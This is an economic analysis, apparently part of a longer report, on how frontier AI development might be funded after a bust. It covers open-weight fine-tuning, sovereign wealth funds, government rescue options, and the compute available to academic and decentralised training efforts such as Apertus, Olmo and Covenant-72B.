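Users could also fine-tune the models, or train them a little further on examples of a particular job. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) describes free software for fine-tuning Muse Spark Open, including by reinforcement learning. If a company used 4 billion tokens of examples, about as many as DeepSeek used to distil R1 into smaller models, the training would take 10²¹ operations by the rule of six operations per active parameter per token. That is about 1,100 hours on an H100, which would cost roughly $3,000 at October's rents. With the usual methods, the company would need about 160 chips at once to hold the model during training, but only for seven hours.

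Fine-tuned models can be combined as well. If two companies start from the same model and train it for different jobs, someone can average their parameters:

combined parameter = α × first model's parameter + (1 − α) × second model's parameter

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the first model contributes. The merged model often keeps much of both skills and takes no more computing power to run than either original. Merging usually fails for models that started from different weights, because the same position in each network serves a different function. Users can still combine those models by sending each question to whichever one handles it best.

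People have already made more than 300,000 models from the Qwen family alone, so this work would go on for years. But it mostly adapts abilities that a model already has. A model trained in 2026 would have no information about later events unless users supplied it, and fine-tuning it on new facts would not make it much better at planning a month of work.

Training a replacement from scratch would cost thousands of times more than fine-tuning. If Meta trained Muse Spark Open on 30 trillion tokens, about twice as many as DeepSeek used for V3, repeating the run would take nearly 4,000 H100s for three months and cost about $23 million. Many companies could afford that, but published weights don't come with the training data or the full recipe, so they would have to rediscover much of both through experiments. Those experiments would probably cost several times as much as the run itself, and the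 resulting model would be about as good as the one they could already download for free.

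## Could governments and sovereign wealth funds take over?

If companies cut their spending on frontier models, states would be the obvious replacement, because they can pay for things that don't make a profit. They already put roughly $176 billion a year into AI and related technology through budgets and sovereign wealth funds, about a quarter of what the four largest hyperscalers plan to spend in 2026. The wealth funds have also mostly backed the same American companies that a contraction would hit.

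### What states spend in a year

Announced totals are a poor guide to yearly public spending on AI. South Korea's 150 trillion won growth fund, for instance, runs for five years, relies on private investors for half its money, and covers batteries and medicines as well as AI. The table converts the main programmes to yearly amounts.

| State or investor | Announced | Per year, $ billion | What the yearly figure covers |
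|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned investors worldwide | – | about 100 | AI and digital technology, 2026 forecast |
| China's government | $55 billion in two national funds | up to 56 | AI investment, 2025 forecast |
| Japan | $65 billion by 2030 | 8 | Chips and AI, 2026 budget |
| South Korea | about $105 billion over five years | 7 | AI, 2026 budget |
| United States | – | 3 | Civilian AI research |
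| European Union | $23 billion for gigafactories | 2 | Supercomputers and smaller AI centres, average for 2021–27 |
| India | $1.25 billion over five years | 0.1 | Expected spending, year to March 2026 |
| Total | | about 176 | |

The first row is the least certain. State-owned investors put $66 billion into AI and digitalisation in 2025, according to The Star's *Sovereign funds move into tech with US$15 trillion* (2026), and the consultancy EY expects more than $100 billion in 2026. "Digitalisation" covers a lot besides frontier AI. China's figure is a Bank of America forecast, and some Chinese state investors may appear in both top rows. The total is therefore probably too high, even though it leaves out the $13.4 billion the Pentagon requested for AI and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, mostly for drones and other vehicles.

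The European Union plans up to five AI gigafactories, data centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Spending the plan's full €20 billion over four years would add about $6 billion a year. But governments can spend far less than they plan. India's government budgeted 20 billion rupees for its AI programme in the year to March 2026, then cut the estimate to about 8 billion.

States would also need new money, because they are already spending the $176 billion. If Amazon and Alphabet stopped their capital spending, the gap would be up to $425 billion a year, and states would have to more than triple their current spending to fill it.

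### Investors in American developers

Abu Dhabi's MGX invests almost entirely in AI. In 2026 it helped lead a $30 billion round for Anthropic and a $122 billion round for OpenAI, and joined a $65 billion Anthropic round and a $20 billion xAI round, according to Ya Libnan's *UAE’s MGX raises one of the biggest AI funds ever* (2026). Those four rounds made up 57% of the $416.6 billion that AI companies had raised by the start of July.

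MGX supplied only part of that, and some of the money it invests isn't Abu Dhabi's. It closed a $49 billion fund in July after turning to outside investors (Dina, 2026, *MGX AI fund hits $50bn as Abu Dhabi courts outsiders*). Those investors could invest less in a slump. The whole fund would cover only 24 days of the four hyperscalers' planned spending.

Other funds have invested in the same companies. IE University's *Sovereign Wealth Funds 2026* (2026) counts 30 AI deals involving sovereign funds between July 2024 and December 2025, worth $118.5 billion. All the model developers it names in those deals are American. The Qatar Investment Authority (QIA) and GIC, one of Singapore's two state investors, both joined Anthropic's $13 billion round in September 2025. Temasek, Singapore's other state investor, makes more but smaller deals, with a median size of $170 million.

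The $118.5 billion is the full size of the deals, so it greatly overstates what the funds paid. QIA and GIC were two of many investors in that Anthropic round. One of the two OpenAI deals on the list, worth $6.6 billion, was a sale of employees' shares, so none of the money reached the company.

American companies received 55% of the value of all sovereign deals in the period, including those outside AI. Without the $55 billion buyout of the games company Electronic Arts, the share would be 47%. The pattern held in the first half of 2026, when almost half of the Gulf funds' $53.9 billion went to the United States and 17% to China, according to Semafor's *Gulf sovereign funds on track for record year* (2026).

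Money from sovereign wealth funds makes OpenAI and Anthropic less dependent on Amazon, Microsoft and Google as shareholders, but not as suppliers. A developer that raises $10 billion in Abu Dhabi spends much of it renting chips from the hyperscalers. If the hyperscalers stopped building data centres, extra Gulf money would mostly push up the rent on existing chips.

### Owners of data centres

A state that owns data centres can keep building when private companies stop. Several state-backed funds have begun investing in them. GIC has joined a $15 billion venture with the data-centre company Equinix, and QIA has a $20 billion partnership with the investment firm Brookfield. MGX put $7 billion into Stargate, the American data-centre programme of OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle.

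These projects are small compared with what replacing the hyperscalers would require. At Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt, the Brookfield partnership's $20 billion would pay for about half a gigawatt. Abu Dhabi is planning a five-gigawatt campus, with OpenAI as an early tenant. Filling it would cost about $190 billion. That is more than the $136 billion that the consultancy Global SWF expects all the Gulf funds together to invest across all sectors in 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Gulf SWFs on track for major investments despite war*).

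The United States also decides how many American chips the Gulf states can have. In November 2025 it allowed Humain, Saudi Arabia's state-owned AI company, and G42, an Abu Dhabi technology group that co-founded MGX, to buy up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. Each allowance equaled roughly 90,000 H100s in peak speed, or about 5% of OpenAI's computing capacity at the time. Washington can approve more, but the Gulf states can't replace American funders without its permission.

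### Sponsors of a national developer

The most independent option is for a state to fund its own frontier developer. Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) launched Humain, its national champion, in May 2025, with plans for a $10 billion partnership with Google Cloud and another with the chipmaker AMD. Humain has an Arabic language model, but most of its plans concern data centres, and in early 2026 it invested $3 billion in xAI, an American developer.

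South Korea chose five teams in 2025 to build national models and planned to eliminate the weaker teams in stages. Japan budgeted about $2.5 billion for 2026 to develop domestic models, data infrastructure and AI for robots. France's state investment bank, Bpifrance, owns shares in Mistral.

None of these programmes is close to frontier scale. Japan's $2.5 billion would have paid Anthropic's compute bill for just over three weeks in the third quarter of 2026, and South Korea's entire AI budget would have paid it for nine weeks. Goswami advises India to adapt open-weight models and spend its compute budget on running them, rather than compete with the hyperscalers. That would help Indians keep using AI after a bust, but it would do little to sustain frontier development.

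China is the exception, because it has large public funds and several developers near the frontier. State-backed investors already own parts of Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. The government could probably replace much of the private money in those companies within months, since DeepSeek's biggest round was about $16 billion. But it could not quickly replace the chips, because Chinese factories can't yet make nearly enough of them.

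### Would sovereign funds buy in a slump?

Sovereign wealth funds have invested in a collapsing industry before. As defaults on American mortgages rose, they put about $41 billion into Western banks within three months.

| Fund | Bank | Date | $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abu Dhabi Investment Authority | Citigroup | November 2007 | 7.5 |
| GIC | UBS | December 2007 | 9.7 |
| China Investment Corporation | Morgan Stanley | December 2007 | 5.6 |
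| Temasek | Merrill Lynch | December 2007 | 4.4 |
| GIC | Citigroup | January 2008 | 6.9 |
| Kuwait Investment Authority | Citigroup and Merrill Lynch | January 2008 | 5.0 |
| Korea Investment Corporation | Merrill Lynch | January 2008 | 2.0 |

The funds had bought far too early. Citigroup's shares fell from about $30 to about $1 by March 2009. Abu Dhabi had to buy Citigroup shares at $31.83 when they were worth about $4, though Kuwait and GIC later sold theirs at a profit. Temasek sold its stake at a loss of several billion dollars.

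Most of the funds did not invest more when the crisis got much worse in September 2008, although Qatar invested in Barclays that autumn. The oil price fell from $147 a barrel in July to under $40 in December, and Gulf governments needed their money to support banks and stock markets at home. The US Treasury put $245 billion into banks, six times as much as the funds had invested.

More encouragingly, PIF bought cheap assets during the pandemic, as the Times Kuwait notes. Its disclosed American shareholdings rose from about $2 billion to nearly $10 billion in early 2020. But it bought existing shares on the stock market, including Disney's and Boeing's, so the companies received none of the money, and it sold many of the shares within months. Likewise, when Mubadala bought FTX's Anthropic shares in 2024, the money went to FTX's creditors.

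Sovereign funds could afford to invest much more. They hold about $15 trillion, so filling the $425 billion annual gap left by Amazon and Alphabet would take less than 3% of their assets a year. However, the largest fund, Norway's, has $2.1 trillion and invests mainly in listed shares. The second largest, China's, has $1.57 trillion but is unlikely to rescue American developers or to be allowed to do so.

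The funds would also be losing money. Norway's fund owned about 1.3% of Nvidia at the end of 2024. If it still held that stake in autumn 2026, Nvidia's fall of nearly $2 trillion cost it about $26 billion in six weeks. Funds that own parts of OpenAI or Anthropic would have to write down those stakes too. Some would see a chance to buy more at a low price. Emirati investors were the likely leaders of OpenAI's round that autumn, when others were pulling back. So the funds would probably rescue one or two favourite developers but not the whole supply chain.

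### The war in the Gulf

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran in February 2026 is a direct test of Gulf commitments, and so far the money has kept flowing. In the first three months of the war, QIA was the only large Gulf fund to slow down, investing about $2 billion less per quarter (Hancock 2026, *The U.S. and Europe feared the Iran conflict*). In October QIA was still making deals even though the war had cut the Qatari government's revenue (Warner and Martin 2026, *Qatar’s wealth fund keeps spending as war slashes government revenue*).

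Global SWF forecasts that the Gulf funds will invest $136 billion in 2026, which would be their second-busiest year on record, according to Martin. To reach that total, they would have to invest about 50% more in the second half than in the first, so the forecast may be too high.

The war has hurt some Gulf states much more than others. Brent crude cost about $73 a barrel when the war began and about $95 in late November, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Gulf’s Guns-and-Butter Problem Could Ripple Across the Globe*. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates can send some oil through pipelines that avoid the Strait of Hormuz, so they gain from the higher price. Qatar ships its liquefied gas through the strait, and Iranian strikes damaged 17% of its export capacity. KPMG (2026) estimates that the damage will cost Qatar $20 billion a year in lost exports, and EnterpriseAM's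 *Is the war reshaping Qatar Investment Authority’s strategy?* estimates that repairs will take five years.

Fitch expects Qatar's government to need funding worth 3.8% of GDP in 2026, excluding QIA's investment income. In an economy of roughly $220 billion, that is about $8 billion, twice what QIA put into AI and digitalisation in 2025. QIA has more than $500 billion and can easily afford to cover this need and keep up its AI investment for a few years. But analysts expect it to spend more at home on infrastructure and reconstruction, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

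About 70% of the investment by Saudi Arabia's Public Investment Fund (PIF) in the four years to 2025 went to domestic projects, according to the CFA Institute. Since the war began, PIF has put more than twice as much into emerging markets as into developed ones. In November, a strike hit its headquarters tower in Riyadh. The Council on Foreign Relations finds that Gulf money still supports American AI, but on tighter terms. The Gulf is therefore a fairly reliable source of money for the moment, though a long war and an AI bust at the same time would put much more strain on that funding.

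### Would Washington rescue the industry?

The American government has the power to rescue AI companies but has said it won't. On November 5, 2025, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said she would like the government to provide a "backstop" for loans to build data centres, meaning that taxpayers would repay the lenders if the borrower could not. The next day David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that there would be no federal bailout and that "if one fails, others will take its place" (The Edge Singapore). *Trump Administration Rules Out AI Backstop Amid OpenAI Uproar* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that officials then said the idea was not being considered.

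Sam Altman also denied that OpenAI wanted guarantees for its data centres. According to Gizmodo, he said helping companies build chip factories in America was a different matter. But Senator Warren's office (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked the White House in March 2025 for "tax credits, loans, and other vehicles" for companies building AI infrastructure. In October it had asked for a chipmakers' tax credit to cover more of the AI supply chain.

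Sacks's argument works if OpenAI fails alone, because Anthropic or Google could take over its customers and staff. It doesn't cover a contraction that hits several developers and their suppliers at once.

The administration's position has since become less clear. In June 2026 Trump said a public partnership with AI companies "would be a beautiful thing", according to *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie* (Lichtenberg, 2026). He was still considering government stakes in November, after falling AI shares revived talk of a bailout, according to *AI Bubble Fears Spark Bailout Debate As Trump Eyes Government Stakes* (Kyrylenko, 2026).

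A government stake might not bring a company new money. In August 2025 the US government took about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in exchange for $8.9 billion, but most of that was grants it had already promised. If OpenAI gave the government shares for nothing, it would gain political protection but no cash.

A loan guarantee would do more for a company like CoreWeave. On the $27 billion it needs in 2027, it might pay 5%, or $1.4 billion a year in interest, instead of the $4.9 billion it would owe at its bonds' November 2026 yield. The likely cost to taxpayers is:

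expected cost = amount guaranteed × chance of default × share of the loan lost

Market prices then implied about a 70% chance of default within five years. If lenders lost half their money in a default, guaranteeing $27 billion would cost taxpayers about $9.5 billion on average. The true cost should be lower, because people who insure debt charge extra for taking the risk.

A guarantee wouldn't get Amazon or Alphabet building again, however. They can already borrow cheaply, so if they stopped, it would be because they no longer expected enough customers. The government would have to become a customer or pay for the data centres outright.

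Opposition to a rescue comes from both left and right. The Revolving Door Project's *RDP Calls for Closing the Door to Any Possibility of AI Bailout* (2026) urges Democrats to reject one in advance, while Kyrylenko, writing in a conservative magazine, objects that government stakes would concentrate power in Washington. Such opposition can disappear in a panic. In 2008 the House of Representatives voted down the $700 billion bank rescue on September 29, shares crashed, and the rescue became law four days later. But the banks held people's savings, so a failure of AI companies would be less frightening unless it also threatened the insurers and banks that had lent to them.

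### Apollo and rivalry between states

The case for public funding depends more on rivalry between countries than on a wish to rescue AI developers. If American and Chinese leaders believe that AI will decide which country is stronger, neither can let its developers stop. The Apollo programme is the usual precedent. President Kennedy proposed a Moon landing in 1961, weeks after a Soviet cosmonaut became the first person in space, and Congress paid for it.

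The next table converts Apollo's share of national income into today's money, using an American GDP of about $32 trillion.

| Spending | Share of US GDP | At 2026 GDP, $ billion |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo at its peak, 1966 | 0.4% | 130 |
| All of NASA, 1966 | 0.7% | 225 |
| All of NASA, 1974 | 0.2% | 65 |
| Amazon and Alphabet, 2026 plans | 1.3% | 425 |
| Four largest hyperscalers, 2026 plans | 2.3% | 740 |

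Replacing Amazon and Alphabet would take the equivalent of more than three Apollo programmes at once. Keeping only the leading independent developers going would cost a state less. OpenAI and Anthropic together were spending about $89 billion a year on compute in autumn 2026, which one programme on Apollo's scale could cover.

An Apollo-sized budget could keep frontier AI advancing, but far more slowly than it does now, because it would not cover the growth in OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute spending. If OpenAI's spending kept tripling each year and Anthropic's kept quadrupling, the two would need about $310 billion after one year and $1.1 trillion after two, which is 3.4% of today's GDP.

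Government funding for Apollo didn't last, either. NASA's budget peaked in 1966, three years before the first Moon landing, and by 1974 had fallen by more than 60% after inflation. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings. Once the United States was clearly winning the space race, Congress had other uses for the money, including the Vietnam War and social programmes. Similarly, if a bust left American AI developers weaker but still ahead of China's, Congress might decide that their lead was safe enough without government funding.

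Military spending supports the view that rivalry will guarantee funding better than the Moon race does. AI has no single goal that would end the competition, as the Moon landing did, and American defence spending never fell below about 4.5% of GDP between the Korean War and 1990. A fifth of that share would be close to $290 billion a year today. But the United States built up its defence spending in response to a war and a rival with nuclear weapons, and it would probably need a similar fear of China to spend as much on AI.

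Governments also build slowly. The EU announced its gigafactories in February 2025 and had not opened the formal competition for sites a year later. By comparison, xAI installed its first 100,000 chips in Memphis in 122 days. A government could avoid some of the delay by paying existing companies to do the work. NASA spent most of Apollo's budget this way.

If the US government paid for frontier AI development mainly for military reasons, it would also want a say in who could use the results. The frontier might then keep advancing while the public, and foreign developers who learn from American models, had less access to the new models.

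## Could universities and non-profit laboratories keep the frontier moving?

Universities and non-profit laboratories could keep inventing methods after a bust, but they couldn't train frontier models. Switzerland's Apertus, probably the largest academic training run so far, used little more than 1% as much compute as the biggest commercial model of its time.

### How much compute academics have

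*Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (Allen and Taufer, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of academic AI researchers. The typical respondent could use about four GPUs (the chips that do most AI training) at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. OpenAI had 1.7 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, which would come to 340 each if shared equally among 5,000 people.

Published papers show a similar pattern. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) counted the GPUs reported in papers at leading language-processing conferences. Among 2025 papers that gave a number, 36% used one or two GPUs and only 12% used nine or more. About half of the papers didn't give full details, so the true shares could differ.

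Four chips are enough for some important work. Four H100s running at 25% utilisation perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second and could repeat the original Transformer experiments in 11 hours. But if Barnett's trend continues, the median compute-heavy innovation of 2028 would take the same four chips 32 years.

### Public research computers

Researchers who need more computing power can apply for time on public machines. In the United States, the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years as a pilot. In September 2026 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded $35 million for a centre to run a permanent version. The NSF also has a $100 million programme for regional computing hubs, starting with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).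 At October's rental prices, $100 million would rent about 4,200 H100s for a year.

European researchers have larger machines. Alps, at the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS), has 10,752 Nvidia GH200 chips, each about as fast as an H100, and JUPITER in Germany has about 24,000. AI groups share them with climate scientists, physicists and many others.

Public supercomputers are also falling behind companies' machines. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading public machines grew 1.9-fold a year between 2019 and March 2025, compared with 2.7-fold for companies' machines. By then the largest public machine, El Capitan, had 22% of the performance of xAI's Colossus. If both trends continued, that share would halve every two years. Most academics can't use El Capitan because it belongs to an American nuclear weapons laboratory.

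### Apertus

The universities ETH Zurich and EPFL developed the language model Apertus with CSCS and released it in September 2025. The team published the training data and code as well as the weights. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) explains that the launch of the Alps supercomputer prompted the project. Switzerland already had the chips, so the team didn't have to raise money for a cluster first.

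The larger Apertus model has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Apertus* that training took 6.74 × 10²⁴ operations and about 6 million chip-hours, which would cost $12 million at $2 per chip-hour. They used up to 4,096 chips and expect that repeating the run would take about 90 days. It would take 59 days at the full speed they measured, so interruptions and other overheads account for about a third of the time.

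Public money covered most of this. CSCS contributed more than 10 million chip-hours to Apertus and related models, according to Swisscom (2025), a Swiss telecoms company that also helped pay for the project. The rest came from the ETH Board, which oversees the two universities.

The team had to adapt a machine designed for many scientific jobs. Coles, Schuppli and colleagues (2026) recount in *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* that the team's web requests looked like a cyberattack to outside internet providers, and that preparing the text slowed storage for other users. Training speed varied widely until engineers moved the data to faster disks and worked around a fault in Nvidia's software. Much of that work should carry over to later models.

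An engineer at Artificialy, a Swiss company that uses Apertus, estimated that the model was about two years behind the best American models at launch (Ibrahim, 2026, *Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*). That is plausible given the difference in training compute. xAI's Grok 4, released two months earlier, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations by Epoch AI's estimate, 74 times as many as Apertus. If better chips and algorithms cut training costs 4.5-fold a year, a group whose budget stayed at Apertus's level would need just under three years to catch up with Grok 4. At the pace of the Apertus run, a run of Grok 4's size would occupy the entire Alps supercomputer for seven years.

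More chips alone would not have put Apertus at the frontier, though. DeepSeek-V3 came out nine months earlier and was trained with half as many operations, yet it was much better at mathematics and programming. The Apertus team chose to leave out websites whose owners objected to AI training, and about 40% of its training text was in languages other than English. DeepSeek's model also had a more efficient design, and its team had more experience.

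CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 of Apertus, which can understand images and audio, in July 2026. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, said that Apertus "is not about competing with frontier models". It is more useful for keeping existing capabilities available. The canton of Ticino, for example, translates sensitive government documents with its own copy, which would keep working if every commercial supplier closed.

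### Olmo

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, makes the other leading fully open models. Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen founded it, and his estate has been its main supporter. In 2025 the NSF and Nvidia promised another $152 million for open models, about half each.

In November 2025, Ai2 released Olmo 3, whose largest version has 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that the process from the start of training to the final evaluation took about 56 days on 1,024 H100s. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $2.75 million. At 25% utilisation, it amounts to about 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a fifth of the Apertus total.

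That price excludes earlier experiments and salaries. Ai2 had roughly 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire. If each cost $300,000 a year, as assumed earlier for data-centre staff, the annual total would be $60 million, more than 20 times the cost of the training run. Many of them work on other projects, but keeping a laboratory like this going would still cost a funder far more than the training run.

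An updated version, Olmo 3.1, was the best fully open model of its size that December. But Olmo 3 correctly answered just under 60% of the graduate-level science questions in GPQA, while Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released the same week, correctly answered about 92%. OpenAI's o1-preview had reached 73% fourteen months earlier.

Ai2's newest language models, the Olmicro models released on November 30, 2026, are much smaller, with between 275 million and 2.7 billion parameters. Ai2 published copies saved throughout training so that researchers can study how abilities develop. Companies rarely make this kind of science possible, and it is valuable, but it won't produce a frontier model.

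### Pooling chips over the internet

Groups without a large cluster could try to combine the chips they already have. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest such training run as of March 2026. Participants in different places, who could join or leave at any time, trained a 72-billion-parameter model on 1.1 trillion tokens.

Chips in a data centre exchange updates after every training step, which would overwhelm an ordinary internet connection. Covenant's participants instead trained their own copies of the model for 30 steps, or about 20 minutes. Each then sent the others only the largest changes to its copy, heavily rounded, which shrank the data more than 146-fold. A program tested whether the contributions improved the model, and the participants averaged the accepted ones before starting the next round. The exchange took 70 seconds, so the chips spent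 about 94.5% of their time training.

The number of participants limited training more than the connections did. Each participant needed at least eight Nvidia B200s, which together cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. On average, 17 participants contributed at once, below the maximum of 20, and the team had to lengthen the training schedule to get through the planned text. The participants' roughly 136 B200s had about the same peak speed as 300 H100s, less than a third of that of the cluster Ai2 used for Olmo 3.

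The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in July 2023. Llama 2 did better on several other tests, though it had trained on nearly twice as much text.

In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) used more ordinary equipment. Over 40 days, they trained a model of 8.6 billion parameters on 330 machines, mostly with consumer GPUs, at 63% of the efficiency of an H100 cluster. They split the model into seven stages so that each participant had to hold only one. The table compares these runs with the others. Its compute figures for the two internet runs assume six operations per parameter per token.

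| Model | Trained on | Operations | Grok 4's compute ÷ this model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Public supercomputer | 6.7 × 10²⁴ | 74 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Non-profit's cluster | about 1.2 × 10²⁴ | about 400 |
| Covenant-72B | Servers over the internet | 4.8 × 10²³ | about 1,000 |
| Pluralis-8B (Agora) | Mostly consumer GPUs over the internet | 2.6 × 10²² | about 19,000 |

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) finds that training AI models over the internet has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. It concludes that frontier-scale runs are probably technically feasible but that organisers are unlikely to gather enough chips this decade. Based on extrapolation from small tests, a run spread across 10,000 participants might also need six times as much compute as one in a data centre to get the same result.

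Volunteers have pooled a lot of computing power before. Folding@home, a project that simulates proteins, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025). Epoch AI calculates that a network with that much power could perform about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, three times the Apertus total but only 4% of Grok 4's. A bust would leave more idle chips that such projects could use. But Covenant rewarded its participants through a cryptocurrency network, and those rewards could lose their value in the same crash.

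### Where new methods come from

Academics have contributed much more to the frontier through ideas than through models. The table shows where six important methods came from and what the first experiments needed.

| Method | Origin | First experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, 2014 | University of Montreal | One GPU for about five days per model |
| Transformer, 2017 | Google | Eight GPUs for up to three and a half days |
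| Better division of compute between model size and text, 2022 | DeepMind | More than 400 training runs |
| Chain-of-thought prompting, 2022 | Google | Existing models of about 100 billion parameters |
| FlashAttention, 2022 | Stanford and the University at Buffalo | Eight GPUs for the main training tests |
| Direct preference optimisation, 2023 | Stanford | Existing models of up to 6 billion parameters |

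Attention began as a way to improve translation. Earlier neural networks had to compress a whole sentence into one list of numbers before translating it. With attention, the network looks back at every word and gives each a score s for its relevance to the word it is about to write. It then averages the information v from all the words, giving more weight to those with high scores:

output = sum of (eˢ × v) ÷ sum of eˢ

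Google's researchers built the Transformer almost entirely out of this operation, though its full advantage appeared only at larger scale.

FlashAttention computes the same formula faster. A text of 16,000 tokens has 256 million pairs of tokens, and older programs wrote a score for every pair to the GPU's main memory, then read them back. The Stanford group noticed that a program can add up both sums in the formula a block at a time, in the small, fast memory next to the processor, without storing the full table. Writing such a program takes great skill at programming GPUs but little compute, and developers can use it at any scale because it gives the same answer as the older programs.

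Direct preference optimisation teaches a model which of two answers people prefer. The usual method had been to train a second model to predict people's preferences and then use reinforcement learning to make the first model score well. The Stanford researchers proved that a single formula could replace both steps:

loss = −log σ(β × [log(p(better) ÷ p₀(better)) − log(p(worse) ÷ p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability that the model now gives an answer, p₀ is that probability before this training, and β controls how far the model may move from where it started. The function σ(x) is 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ), so the loss falls as the better answer becomes more likely relative to the worse one. Meta later used the method on Llama 3.1 405B, a model almost 70 times larger than any in the Stanford experiments.

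Only DeepMind's finding required many training runs. Chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning before answering, needed a large model but no new training. Academics could discover a similar technique today with an open-weight model. They depend on companies for models to study, so a bust would leave them with the existing models but fewer new ones.

The main sources of the efficiency gains described earlier, the Transformer and the better division of compute, both came from company laboratories, although the Transformer relied on an idea from a university. These examples are famous successes, so they don't show how many academic ideas failed when tried on larger models.

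*The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) found that groups with little compute had written some highly cited papers, though more compute seemed to help. But citation counts are also a limited guide to who could advance the frontier, because researchers choose questions that suit their equipment, and a paper can be influential without improving frontier models.

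If the frontier developers stopped, academics would have to do more of the large-scale testing themselves. Repeating the Apertus run with one change would occupy all of Alps for about five weeks, so researchers could test around ten ideas a year on it if nobody else used it. OpenAI's 2026 experiment budget, estimated earlier at $22 billion, would pay for more than 1,000 runs of that size at October's rental prices.

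### Would academia gain from a bust?

Cheap chips would be the clearest benefit. The NSF's $100 million for regional hubs would buy 2,500 H100s at the original price of $40,000 each, including servers. At a fifth of that price, as in the earlier bankruptcy example, it would buy 12,500, more chips than Alps has. The hubs would then need about $38 million a year for power, space and staff.

Universities might also get back some researchers who left for companies, along with their unpublished knowledge of what works at scale. In 2026 Microsoft hired Ai2's former chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and several colleagues, including Hanna Hajishirzi, one of the leaders of Olmo. According to GeekWire's *Microsoft hires former Ai2 CEO Ali Farhadi and key researchers*, Farhadi, Hajishirzi and another recruit kept their posts at the University of Washington. That would make it easy for them to return. Younger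 researchers would need someone to create jobs for them.

Universities and non-profit laboratories would find it difficult to keep the frontier moving on current budgets. Allen and Taufer report that the NSF's total funding held steady in fiscal 2025, but that it made about 20% fewer new grants and the share of applications it funded fell from 26% to 19%. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that overall federal research funding is set to fall in 2027 despite the pledge. The NSF's award for ACCESS, the main programme for allocating time on American research computers, also ends in 2027.

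Academia depends on the AI companies as well. Nvidia and Microsoft donated computing and support to the NAIRR pilot. Google is giving Ai2 about $5 million in cash and $1.8 million in cloud credits to develop a climate model (Bishop 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). In a bust, companies would probably cut the cash first. They might keep giving credits, since lending out idle chips costs them little, but labs can't pay students' salaries with credits.
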